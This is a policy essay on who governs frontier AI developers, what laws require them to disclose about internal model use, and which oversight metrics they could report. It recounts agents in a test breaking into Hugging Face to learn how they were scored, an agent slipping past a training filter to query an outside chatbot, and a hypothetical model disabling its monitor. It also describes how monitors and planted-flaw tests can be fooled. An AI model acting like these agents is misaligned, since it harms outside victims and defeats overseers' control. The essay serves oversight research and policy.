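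The largest outside investors are often suppliers too. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at more than $100 billion each. Both hold mainly non-voting shares, but Anthropic trains and runs Claude on their chips, as well as on chips from Nvidia and AMD. Google also competes with Anthropic. A supplier could slow Anthropic down by refusing to provide more chips, and one that hosts its systems could physically switch them off, whether or not its contract allows this.

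Suppliers have strong reasons not to do either. Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. A supplier that cut the company off over a safety concern would lose a huge customer and reduce the value of its investment. Another supplier might also take its place. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic manages its different chips as a single pool, which should make it easier to move work between them.

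Governments have the widest powers. They can ban a product, seize equipment, tax profits and set conditions on a company's structure, as California did with OpenAI. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit by advocacy groups alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But legislation and court cases take time, and the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

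| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | What risks to report and which safeguards to recommend | The chief executive |
| Chief executive | Which models to train, release or pause | The board, and at OpenAI the safety committee |
| Board of directors | Who is chief executive, and major company policies | Whoever elects the directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Who sits on OpenAI's board, and, through its committee, whether to halt a release | Courts and attorneys general, within the law and the 2025 agreement |
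| Anthropic's trust | Four of Anthropic's seven directors | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Anthropic's founders | The other three directors and most shareholder votes | Courts, if the founders break the law |
| Ordinary investors | Whether to buy or sell shares | Nobody, but at Anthropic the founders can outvote them |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Whether to sell more compute | Governments; a rival supplier can also make their refusal ineffective |
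| Deployers | Where to use a system and what it may do | The developer, regulators and courts |
| Governments | Laws, penalties and their own purchases | Courts, legislatures and voters |

### Who made the decisions in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and only then moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later found that the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the break-in. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

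For over a week, the formal chain of authority made little difference because the people at the top of it, Altman, the board and the safety committee, didn't know there was anything to decide. Hugging Face noticed the attack and could defend its own computers, but it had no power over agents running at another company.

OpenAI slowed down once it understood what had happened. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

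A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around a filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

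A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI continued to work on successors, and by November it was describing how its staff had developed GPT-6.2 Astra.

These decisions delayed OpenAI and are evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes stop without an order from a court or regulator. OpenAI chose when to stop, what counted as enough evidence and when to start again. The safety committee could have halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra if Altman had wanted to go ahead. But he and the committee would have agreed in this case, so the episode doesn't show what happens when they disagree. Outsiders who thought the pauses were too short couldn't extend them without persuading OpenAI or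 a government.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may reach dangerous abilities first. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

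The change also shows how little outsiders can rely on a company's voluntary pledge. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Customers, governments and people who had joined the company because of the pledge had no vote. California's attorney general, by contrast, has a say in whether OpenAI can get out of its agreement on the safety committee.

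OpenAI also decided who could use Astra's full abilities. In September, it classed Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version it sold to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI based the decision on its own safety framework, under which Altman or the person he designates makes the final judgement.

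This restriction makes it harder for criminals to use Astra to break into a hospital. It may also leave the hospital with weaker tools to find security flaws in its own systems, unless OpenAI puts the hospital or its security supplier on the list. The more useful a restricted ability is, the more power the company gains from choosing who may have it. A government could demand access or write rules for such lists, but a hospital that OpenAI turned down would have to persuade the company to reconsider or wait for a rival's model.

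### The organisations that use the models

A deployer's choices, such as whether a person checks the system's output, often affect the public more directly than the developer's decisions. Suppose a city receives 2,000 housing benefit applications a week and buys an AI system to help. A caseworker needs about 15 minutes to check an application properly, so checking them all would take 500 hours a week and require more than 13 full-time staff. The city keeps only four caseworkers, who have about 150 hours a week between them.

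If the city asks the four caseworkers to approve every decision, they have four and a half minutes for each one and will probably end up signing most of what the system proposes. The city could instead let the system grant benefits alone but require a caseworker to decide every refusal. If the system recommends refusing a fifth of the applications, the caseworkers have 400 cases a week and more than 22 minutes for each. With the same staff and the same AI, a person then really does decide before anyone loses their rent money, but nobody catches the payments that the system should have refused.

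This arrangement depends on a model that the city doesn't control. Suppose the developer replaces it with a new version that recommends refusing two-fifths of applications. The caseworkers now have 800 cases and about 11 minutes for each, although no city official has changed any rule. The officials may not realise why the queue has grown. They could detect such a change by testing each new version on a few hundred old applications before using it, and comparing the results with experienced caseworkers' decisions.

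If the developer withdraws the model, the city needs 500 hours of work a week from staff who have only 150 hours available. It can switch to another supplier, but only after testing the new system. The city's independence depends on how many caseworkers it keeps, how much notice its contract guarantees, and whether it has already tested an alternative. Keeping caseworkers, securing notice and testing alternatives all cost money that the AI system was supposed to save. An applicant who loses her benefit has even less choice. She can appeal against the city's decision, but she has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model it supplied.

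A national government has much more bargaining power than a city, but it can still come into conflict with a developer. Moran reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over agreements on the military use of its models. Such disputes are hard to judge because both sides can claim to be checking the other's power. An elected government may reasonably object when a private company limits what its army can do within the law. But a company that refuses to supply AI for a particular use acts as a check on the government, as a soldier or an official does by refusing an order. That check disappears if the government can punish the company until it agrees, but if the company can always refuse, its unelected executives have a veto over public policy.

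### The case for and against private control

The companies' strongest claim to make these decisions is that they understand the systems best. A legislator would struggle to tell whether a strange result in a training run was a bug or an early sign of danger. Companies can also act within days, as OpenAI's pauses show, while a law may take years. A founder with secure control can turn down profitable but risky work without fearing that shareholders will replace him. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic tells investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if this lowers the value of their shares.

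Amodei went further when Anthropic went public. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz finds a narrower commitment in the filing. He concludes that Anthropic will voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

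The people who would have to slow that work down would gain a great deal from continuing. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion. Even after giving away 80 per cent, he would have around $4 billion. Money may not be his main motive, and he has less to gain from a larger fortune because he has pledged to give most of it away. But he and his colleagues have spent years arguing that it is better for them to build this technology than for someone else to, and that belief could make it just as hard for them to stop as the money does.

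Anthropic could probably afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it has since raised roughly $105 billion by issuing shares. That would cover the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, even without new sales. A pause in training also wouldn't stop customers from paying for existing models.

A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic's commitments before the end of 2030 come to about $447.5 billion, nearly twice the money it now has. If customers moved to a rival's better model during the pause, Anthropic would have to borrow, renegotiate or sell more shares at a lower price. The founders could still outvote any shareholder who objected, but the company would still owe its suppliers. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are fairly weak evidence about whether any company would stop for a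 year while its competitors continued.

Replacing the companies' executives with public officials would not remove the conflict of interest. A government may want military power, tax revenue or victory over another country as much as a company wants profit. An arrangement is more promising if someone who doesn't gain from a release can stop it and has enough information to know when to do so. OpenAI's safety committee has that power on paper. Whether it has enough information is harder to judge because, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker, these companies don't have to make very much public.

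## What must be disclosed now, and what stays hidden?

Companies that train frontier models must publish their safety policies and describe each new model when they release it. They must reveal much less about the systems they use only internally, even though those systems now write most of the code for the next ones. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, it is still unclear whether the main AI law covers internal use.

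### From first internal use to public release

Imagine that a company in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Dublin, is training a model called Heron in early 2027, using more than 10^26 calculations. Its revenue last year was above $500 million, the threshold that Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* gives for a "large frontier developer" under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use.

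Before anyone uses Heron, the company must already have a safety framework on its website. The framework explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. In New York, the company must also register with a state office and renew the registration every two years, but the registration does not reveal that Heron exists.

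The EU may learn about Heron itself. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. But this duty, too, applies only if the Act covers the model.

In February, training ends and thirty engineers try Heron on their own code. The company doesn't have to tell California or New York about this. Under both state laws, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so the public report on Heron isn't due yet.

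By March, thousands of copies of Heron are designing and running experiments for its successor. The company must follow its own framework, which has to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Neither state law defines "extensively", so the company could reasonably say that use by thirty engineers doesn't qualify. It might also say that the thousands of copies are still part of testing, but that would be much harder to believe.

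The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these summaries are due every three months or on another schedule. If the company sent one at the end of February and began using Heron extensively the next day, the state might not hear about it until the end of May. According to the law's official digest on Plural, a site that tracks legislation, companies file the summaries confidentially and California's public records law doesn't apply to them, so a journalist who asked for the one on Heron would not get it.

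Officials get only a summary. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state's law requires the company to hand over its test results or incident logs, or gives officials an independent way to check what the company tells them.

In April, Heron switches off a monitor that was slowing it down. California gives a company 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives it 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Heron's behaviour may not qualify. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury, as does any harm from a catastrophic risk. Deceiving the developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the model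 does so outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that Heron was only being careless, the state will probably never learn what happened.

The company releases Heron in June and now has to publish a transparency report. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the report must include the model's intended uses and limits, summaries of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, and the role outside evaluators played in those assessments. If the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, it also gives the EU's AI Office a much more detailed Model Report.

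| Stage | California and New York | European Union | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety framework; registration in New York | Notice to the Commission, if the Act applies | The framework |
| First internal trials | Nothing | Disputed | Nothing |
| Extensive internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Disputed; probably only a general safety framework | Nothing |
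| Critical or serious incident | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Anonymous totals in California's annual report |
| Public release | Transparency report | Model Report to the AI Office | The transparency report |

The public therefore learns most about Heron on the day it goes on sale, after the company has used it extensively for at least three months. By then, Heron may have helped to build a successor that is unknown outside the company. Such delays are normal. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Much of this time goes into safety testing, so a law that only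 pushed companies to release models sooner could make things worse by cutting that testing short.

### Does the EU's law cover internal use?

The AI Act applies to a system once its provider "puts it into service", which the Act defines to include supplying it for the provider's own use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, describes how the law could therefore cover internal systems. The Act arguably applies if engineers in Dublin work with Heron, even if Heron is not for sale. It might also apply if Heron runs only in San Francisco but the Dublin office uses its output.

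The company's lawyers can reply that the Act's rules for general-purpose models such as Heron refer to "placing on the market", and the company hasn't sold Heron to anyone. Against this argument, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) cites Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent that does research needs tools and permissions, so it will nearly always be part of such a system.

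The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with "systemic risk", the category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The wording therefore favours covering Heron, but recitals only guide a court's interpretation and can't create a duty by themselves.

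The company might instead argue that Heron is a research tool, since the Act exempts systems that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly and gives the example of a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Heron's research produces the company's next commercial model, so it would be hard to call it purely scientific. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, which gives the company a reason to describe Heron as "in testing" for as long as it can.

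Even if the Act covers Heron from March, the AI Office may not learn much. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal system, the office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the Code requires the detailed Model Report only when a model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 97. If building Heron into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should also be due in March. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a company can argue that the report isn't due until June.

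### What the laws leave out

In April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would first use their most advanced AI systems internally, and might never release some of them. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have since made such coverage explicit, which is progress. But regulators can use these powers well only if they know what is happening inside the companies.

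Officials can learn about a product on sale from customers who complain, researchers who test it and rivals who look for faults, but they have none of these sources for a system used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need to know that a system exists before they can demand documents about it, but need those documents to find out that it exists. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins. Stix and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies describe a system's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally.

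Internal systems also change with no clear point at which a new report is due. Both state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a modified model needs fresh disclosures. Suppose the company makes Heron 2 per cent better at research tasks every week, and counts only a 10 per cent improvement as substantial. After twelve weeks Heron is 27 per cent better, yet no weekly change has come close to 10 per cent. Comparing each version with the last one the company formally assessed, instead of with last week's, would solve this particular problem, but the laws don't require it.

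None of these laws sets standard indicators for how much of the work of AI development is done by AI, and this is their most important omission for judging who controls that development. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. If people chose every experiment at one company and AI agents chose most of them at another, both companies could sincerely tell California that the catastrophic risk from internal use remains low, and an official could not see the difference from their summaries.

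Nearly everything known about self-improving AI comes from figures that companies chose to publish. Pistillo and colleagues call these disclosures sporadic. They add that the reports on released models don't supply the missing information, because each covers a single model rather than how the company organises its research. A company could stop publishing these figures without breaking any of the three laws. There are proposals for standard indicators, including some in bills before Congress, but none is mandatory.

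The laws also target a danger other than concentrated power. California, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage. A chief executive could greatly increase his power by quietly keeping the best system for himself, or by training it to put his interests above the company's. The company might have nothing to report, because this could happen long before anyone died or lost money.

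California's penalties are also weak. Bloomberg Government puts the fine at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which would hurt even the largest companies, but only if the Act applies.

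### What AI researchers expect

Many people who build these systems expect more of them to stay hidden. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each: seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, and five people from other firms and nonprofits. They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations.

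Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This prediction seems broader than the one that companies would keep research-capable models to themselves, which had less support. Participants most often raised concerns about power concentration and faster progress out of public view.

The participants were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. But almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. People can support disclosure without agreeing on where the danger begins, but to support a red line they have to choose a point and defend it.

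A red line also depends on transparency. Field and colleagues mention a statement by an international group of scientists that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". At Anthropic, a person still approves the work that Claude leads, so the company might be well within this limit or meet it only formally. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how the approvals work. One participant from a frontier company was confident that if a company tried to keep such systems to itself, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them", but the government would first have to find out.

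The interviews took place before SB 53 became law, and with so few participants, the broad pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Field and colleagues also used Claude to classify the participants' positions for their charts, and it may have misclassified some. Nearly everyone can favour "transparency" while disagreeing about what companies should disclose and to whom, and the burden on companies depends on those details.

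### A breach that came to light late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to reports, the agent got in on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and the company notified the Australian government on 10 September. If these dates are right, the government did not know for twelve weeks that an AI agent had entered one of its systems.

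Most of that time probably passed before OpenAI knew either. A deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part of the delay. It also gives a company little reason to look harder at its agents' records, because a company that hasn't found an incident has nothing to report. Once OpenAI knew, it took between ten and forty days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

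California's 15-day rule probably didn't apply, so it doesn't settle whether that was too slow. A breach that injures nobody counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves harm from a catastrophic risk or certain kinds of deception by the model. Even if the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office, not the Australian government.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says that OpenAI has not revealed whether it reported the Australian breach to the Office, and that it did not report another incident in May involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty in light of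 its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed, and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

These incidents had victims outside the company, who could find traces of the intrusion in their own systems, as Hugging Face did in July. But if an agent sabotages a safety test inside the company that made it, the sabotage leaves no traces that outsiders could find.

### Public registers of automated decisions

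Information about an AI system's deployer is usually more useful to the people affected than information about its developer. Someone refused housing benefit wants to know whether software recommended the refusal and whether a person really considered her case. Several governments keep public registers that could help her with the first question.

The United Kingdom has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe what a tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, a committee of MPs found only 33 records, far fewer than the number of tools departments were likely using.

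US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part. Congress's auditors also found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 agencies' inventories they checked in 2023.

The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, which include those that help decide who gets public benefits. Providers of these systems and public bodies that use them will have to register, but private companies that only use them won't. Entries about policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public can't see. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for this kind of high-risk system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

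California's experience shows the risk of relying on agencies to classify their own software. The state must keep an inventory of its high-risk automated decision systems, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. In 2025 the state's technology department reported that the agencies it had surveyed had no such systems, although the prison service was using software to score people's risk of reoffending. An agency can leave software off the list if it regards the software as only advising staff, even if staff nearly always follow the advice.

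Even a complete record would answer only part of the benefit applicant's question. It might correctly show that a caseworker approves every decision, but not that the caseworker has four and a half minutes for each. It might include the name of the supplier's model, but not the fact that a new version has doubled the number of refusals. To show changes like this, a register would need regularly updated figures, such as how many recommendations staff reject and how many decisions applicants overturn on appeal.

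### What secrecy can protect

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. SB 53 lets them cut material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. PolicyRisk adds that companies must explain each cut and keep the full version for five years, so investigators can at least find out later what was removed.

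Security is the strongest reason for keeping information hidden. A company should not publish its model weights, a map of the defences around them, or instructions for an attack that still works. If testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public needs to know that the danger exists, but not which questions produced the useful answers. Privacy also justifies withholding most transcripts of agents' work, because they can contain customers' data and messages between staff.

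None of this is a good reason to hide how many serious incidents a company had, what share of its agents' work people review, or which decisions it reserves for people. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some such figures, with no obvious harm to their security. Similarly, a benefits office can publish how often its system wrongly accuses someone of fraud without revealing the warning signs it looks for, which applicants could then avoid.

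Trade secrets are harder to judge. If a company announced in March that Heron existed and was running thousands of experiments, its rivals would learn that they were behind and might rush to catch up. They could also infer from a detailed breakdown of the company's compute which research looked promising. But rivals can do much less with such news once Heron is on sale, so protecting trade secrets mostly justifies delaying disclosure. The company could tell a regulator in March and the public in June.

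Telling only the regulator gives officials knowledge that voters and legislators lack. If a head of government wanted to work with a company to gain power, nobody who could stop them would see the confidential report. Sending it to a legislative committee that includes the opposition would make such collusion harder, though it would also add some risk of a leak.

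## What should companies report so that outsiders can see where decisions are made?

Companies should report which decisions they reserve for people, how often those people catch a bad proposal, and how much their AI agents may do without asking a person. They mostly publish how much work the agents do, and outsiders can't tell from this whether the agents have taken over decisions too.

### What researchers want to measure

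In September 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues called for standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether one has begun, and how people oversee the AI systems that do research. Chan had already worked out many of the details in March with four other researchers. Their paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), describes 14 indicators, most of which only the companies can collect.

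A company could report several indicators of how much of the work AI does, including how it divides its compute between training, experiments and its own agents, how many researchers it employs, and how they spend their time. Software could classify what is on researchers' screens and record how their days shift from writing code to checking code written by agents. Another indicator is compute's share of the research budget, which should rise as AI replaces staff but can also rise for other reasons. If a company spends $900 million a year on research compute and $100 million on everything else, compute's share is 90 per cent. Adding a $1 billion training run raises that share to 95 per cent, although nobody's job has changed. The number of researchers can also mislead. While agents still need people to choose the direction of research, each of those people becomes more valuable, so a company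 might keep hiring until shortly before it needs hardly any researchers.

The pace of progress is easier to measure. A company can check how much compute its newest methods need to reach a benchmark score it first reached a year ago. If they need half as much as it took then, efficiency has doubled, though agents may not have caused the improvement. The March paper also suggests comparing teams, for example on whether AI speeds up the safety staff as much as the staff who make models more capable. If it doesn't, the company may build stronger systems faster than it learns to control them.

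The indicators of oversight have the most to do with power. Each time a company approves a large training run or a release, the people responsible would answer a short survey about AI's role, such as whether it drafted the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. The company would also list what agents may do without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and count the times agents tried to sabotage experiments or hide what they had done. Chan and colleagues warn that people may understate AI's role in their decisions to protect their reputations, and that a written list of permissions can differ from what a team allows in practice.

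### Apollo Research's proposed standard

Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US standards body, to quickly draw up a minimum standard. They focus on review and decisions because measures such as the share of code written by AI are already close to their maximum. Apollo Research tests AI monitors, so it could gain business from such a standard.

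To find out how much gets past the checks, a company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. US airport security already does something similar by adding false images of weapons to its screeners' X-ray displays.

Companies that test their oversight by planting flaws should report how many of those flaws reached a person, as well as how many went unnoticed. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 180 and people find 5 of the other 20, so 15, or 7.5 per cent, go unnoticed. Flagging a flaw doesn't fix it, though, and at Anthropic further automated review filters out nearly all flags before a person sees them. If such filtering dropped 100 of the 180 flagged flaws, people would have seen only 85 of the 200. Companies would probably still miss more real flaws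 than the test suggests, because both reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Under the standard, companies would also record the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. When an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, a person was looking into it within 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A report covering only the first two steps would have left out almost nine-tenths of the total time and made the response look excellent. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of an agent's work, but this doesn't show how long it takes to fix the problems they find.

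A surge in flags would lengthen these review times, and Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat that as an alarm. But a company that reported only the average time for completed reviews could hide a large backlog. If it received 5,000 flags at once and reviewed 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. After the first week, though, it would report an average wait of three or four days, with 4,950 cases still open. Companies should therefore also report the number of open cases and the age of the oldest.

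To show who chooses the direction of research, companies would rate each type of task on the scale from AL0 to AL5. A breakdown by task reveals more than a company-wide average, but it can still hide lines of research that agents run from start to finish. If AI leads a quarter each of the coding, experiments and analysis, all of that work could belong to the same lines of research. The proposed standard therefore adds a warning for any line in which AI leads every task. A company could avoid the warning by leaving one trivial task in each line to a person, so reporting the share of tasks that AI leads in each line would be better.

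An agent that chooses its own experiments can't do much without hardware. Companies should report how much compute agents may spend on experiments without approval, and whether agents have access to training runs and to the tests that evaluate models. These limits have to cover groups of agents. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents at Anthropic could spend $100 a day, together they could spend $3 million a day, or more than $1 billion a year, without any of them exceeding its allowance.

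Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model internally or to the public, weakening the monitoring of agents, or shutting agents down. They would describe every case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. The list would take little work to produce, and outsiders would probably learn more from it than from any other item in the standard, but it would not fully show where power is concentrated. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about losing control of AI. A company might do well on all their measures even if its chief executive personally approved every training run and nobody could overrule that executive. The list should therefore also state which office makes each decision, who can overrule it, and whether any executive is exempt from monitoring.

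Someone with the right to decide may sign whatever an agent proposes. To test for this, companies would plant bad proposals and count how many of them people reject. This is the closest the standard comes to measuring real authority, but companies make too few such decisions to run many tests. If people reject nine of ten planted proposals, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the company also has to report how often the same people reject sound proposals.

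### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also studied how programmers review one another's changes in public AI projects. By mid-2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for those that didn't. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by then, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over more code. Because comments are a poor measure of understanding, Bodkin and colleagues would rather question people directly.

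Independent auditors working inside the company would choose a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, however many agents produced it. They would study it without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would resemble a doctoral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members would be allowed to use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.

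Suppose agents have changed how the next model's training data is selected, and two engineers approved the change. The auditors might ask what the new filter discards, which alternatives the engineers rejected and how they would notice if it went wrong. It would not be enough to answer that the tests passed. The team must understand in depth the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for the team's decisions, and be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer each important question. The auditors assess what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying the code the night before the audit doesn't help, at least in principle.

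If the team fails, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that someone understands it. If the gap is in a less important area, the team passes conditionally and gets a deadline to fix it. The work also goes on hold if the meeting doesn't take place in time. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company must not punish individuals for bad answers, because staff who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

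The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a quarter of the company's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. But even if a company passed all 17 audits, up to 16 per cent of its work could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence.

The great advantage of comprehension audits is that the company stops when people no longer understand a piece of work, whatever share of it AI did. It is hard to say what a government should do when the share of a company's research led by AI rises, because nobody knows whether the danger begins at 40 per cent or 80 per cent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager decides for herself only if she has learned enough to judge the options, and the audit tests whether she has. It can't test whether she would dare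 to refuse a proposal that her boss wanted her to approve.

No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which failures wouldn't restrict development. They acknowledge that qualified auditors are scarce, that the grading rules need practice, and that companies in a race will want to weaken the process. A harder problem would come if AI research became too difficult for people to follow. Teams would then repeatedly fail honest audits, and the company would have to stop or accept a lower standard of understanding, just when its agents were making the fastest progress and its rivals' agents might be too.

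### How good figures can mislead

Companies can use the same term for different things. "Human review" might mean a quick glance at one company and a day's work at another, so even if both report that people reviewed 80 per cent of their AI-written code, the figures aren't comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI already use the same list of research tasks, but outsiders can't compare their results because Anthropic reports automation levels and OpenAI reports success rates. Chan and colleagues also expect some companies to understate automation because they fear government intervention. A company that wants to impress investors has an incentive to overstate it.

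A measure becomes less reliable once a company has to meet a target for it. Suppose a regulator demands a remedy within 24 hours of each flag. The company could hire more reviewers, or it could make its monitors less sensitive. If it halved the number of flags that way, its reviewers would finish sooner even though the agents behaved no better. Tests with planted flaws would reveal this, because the monitors would miss more of the flaws. Regulators should therefore never look at response times without the results of those tests.

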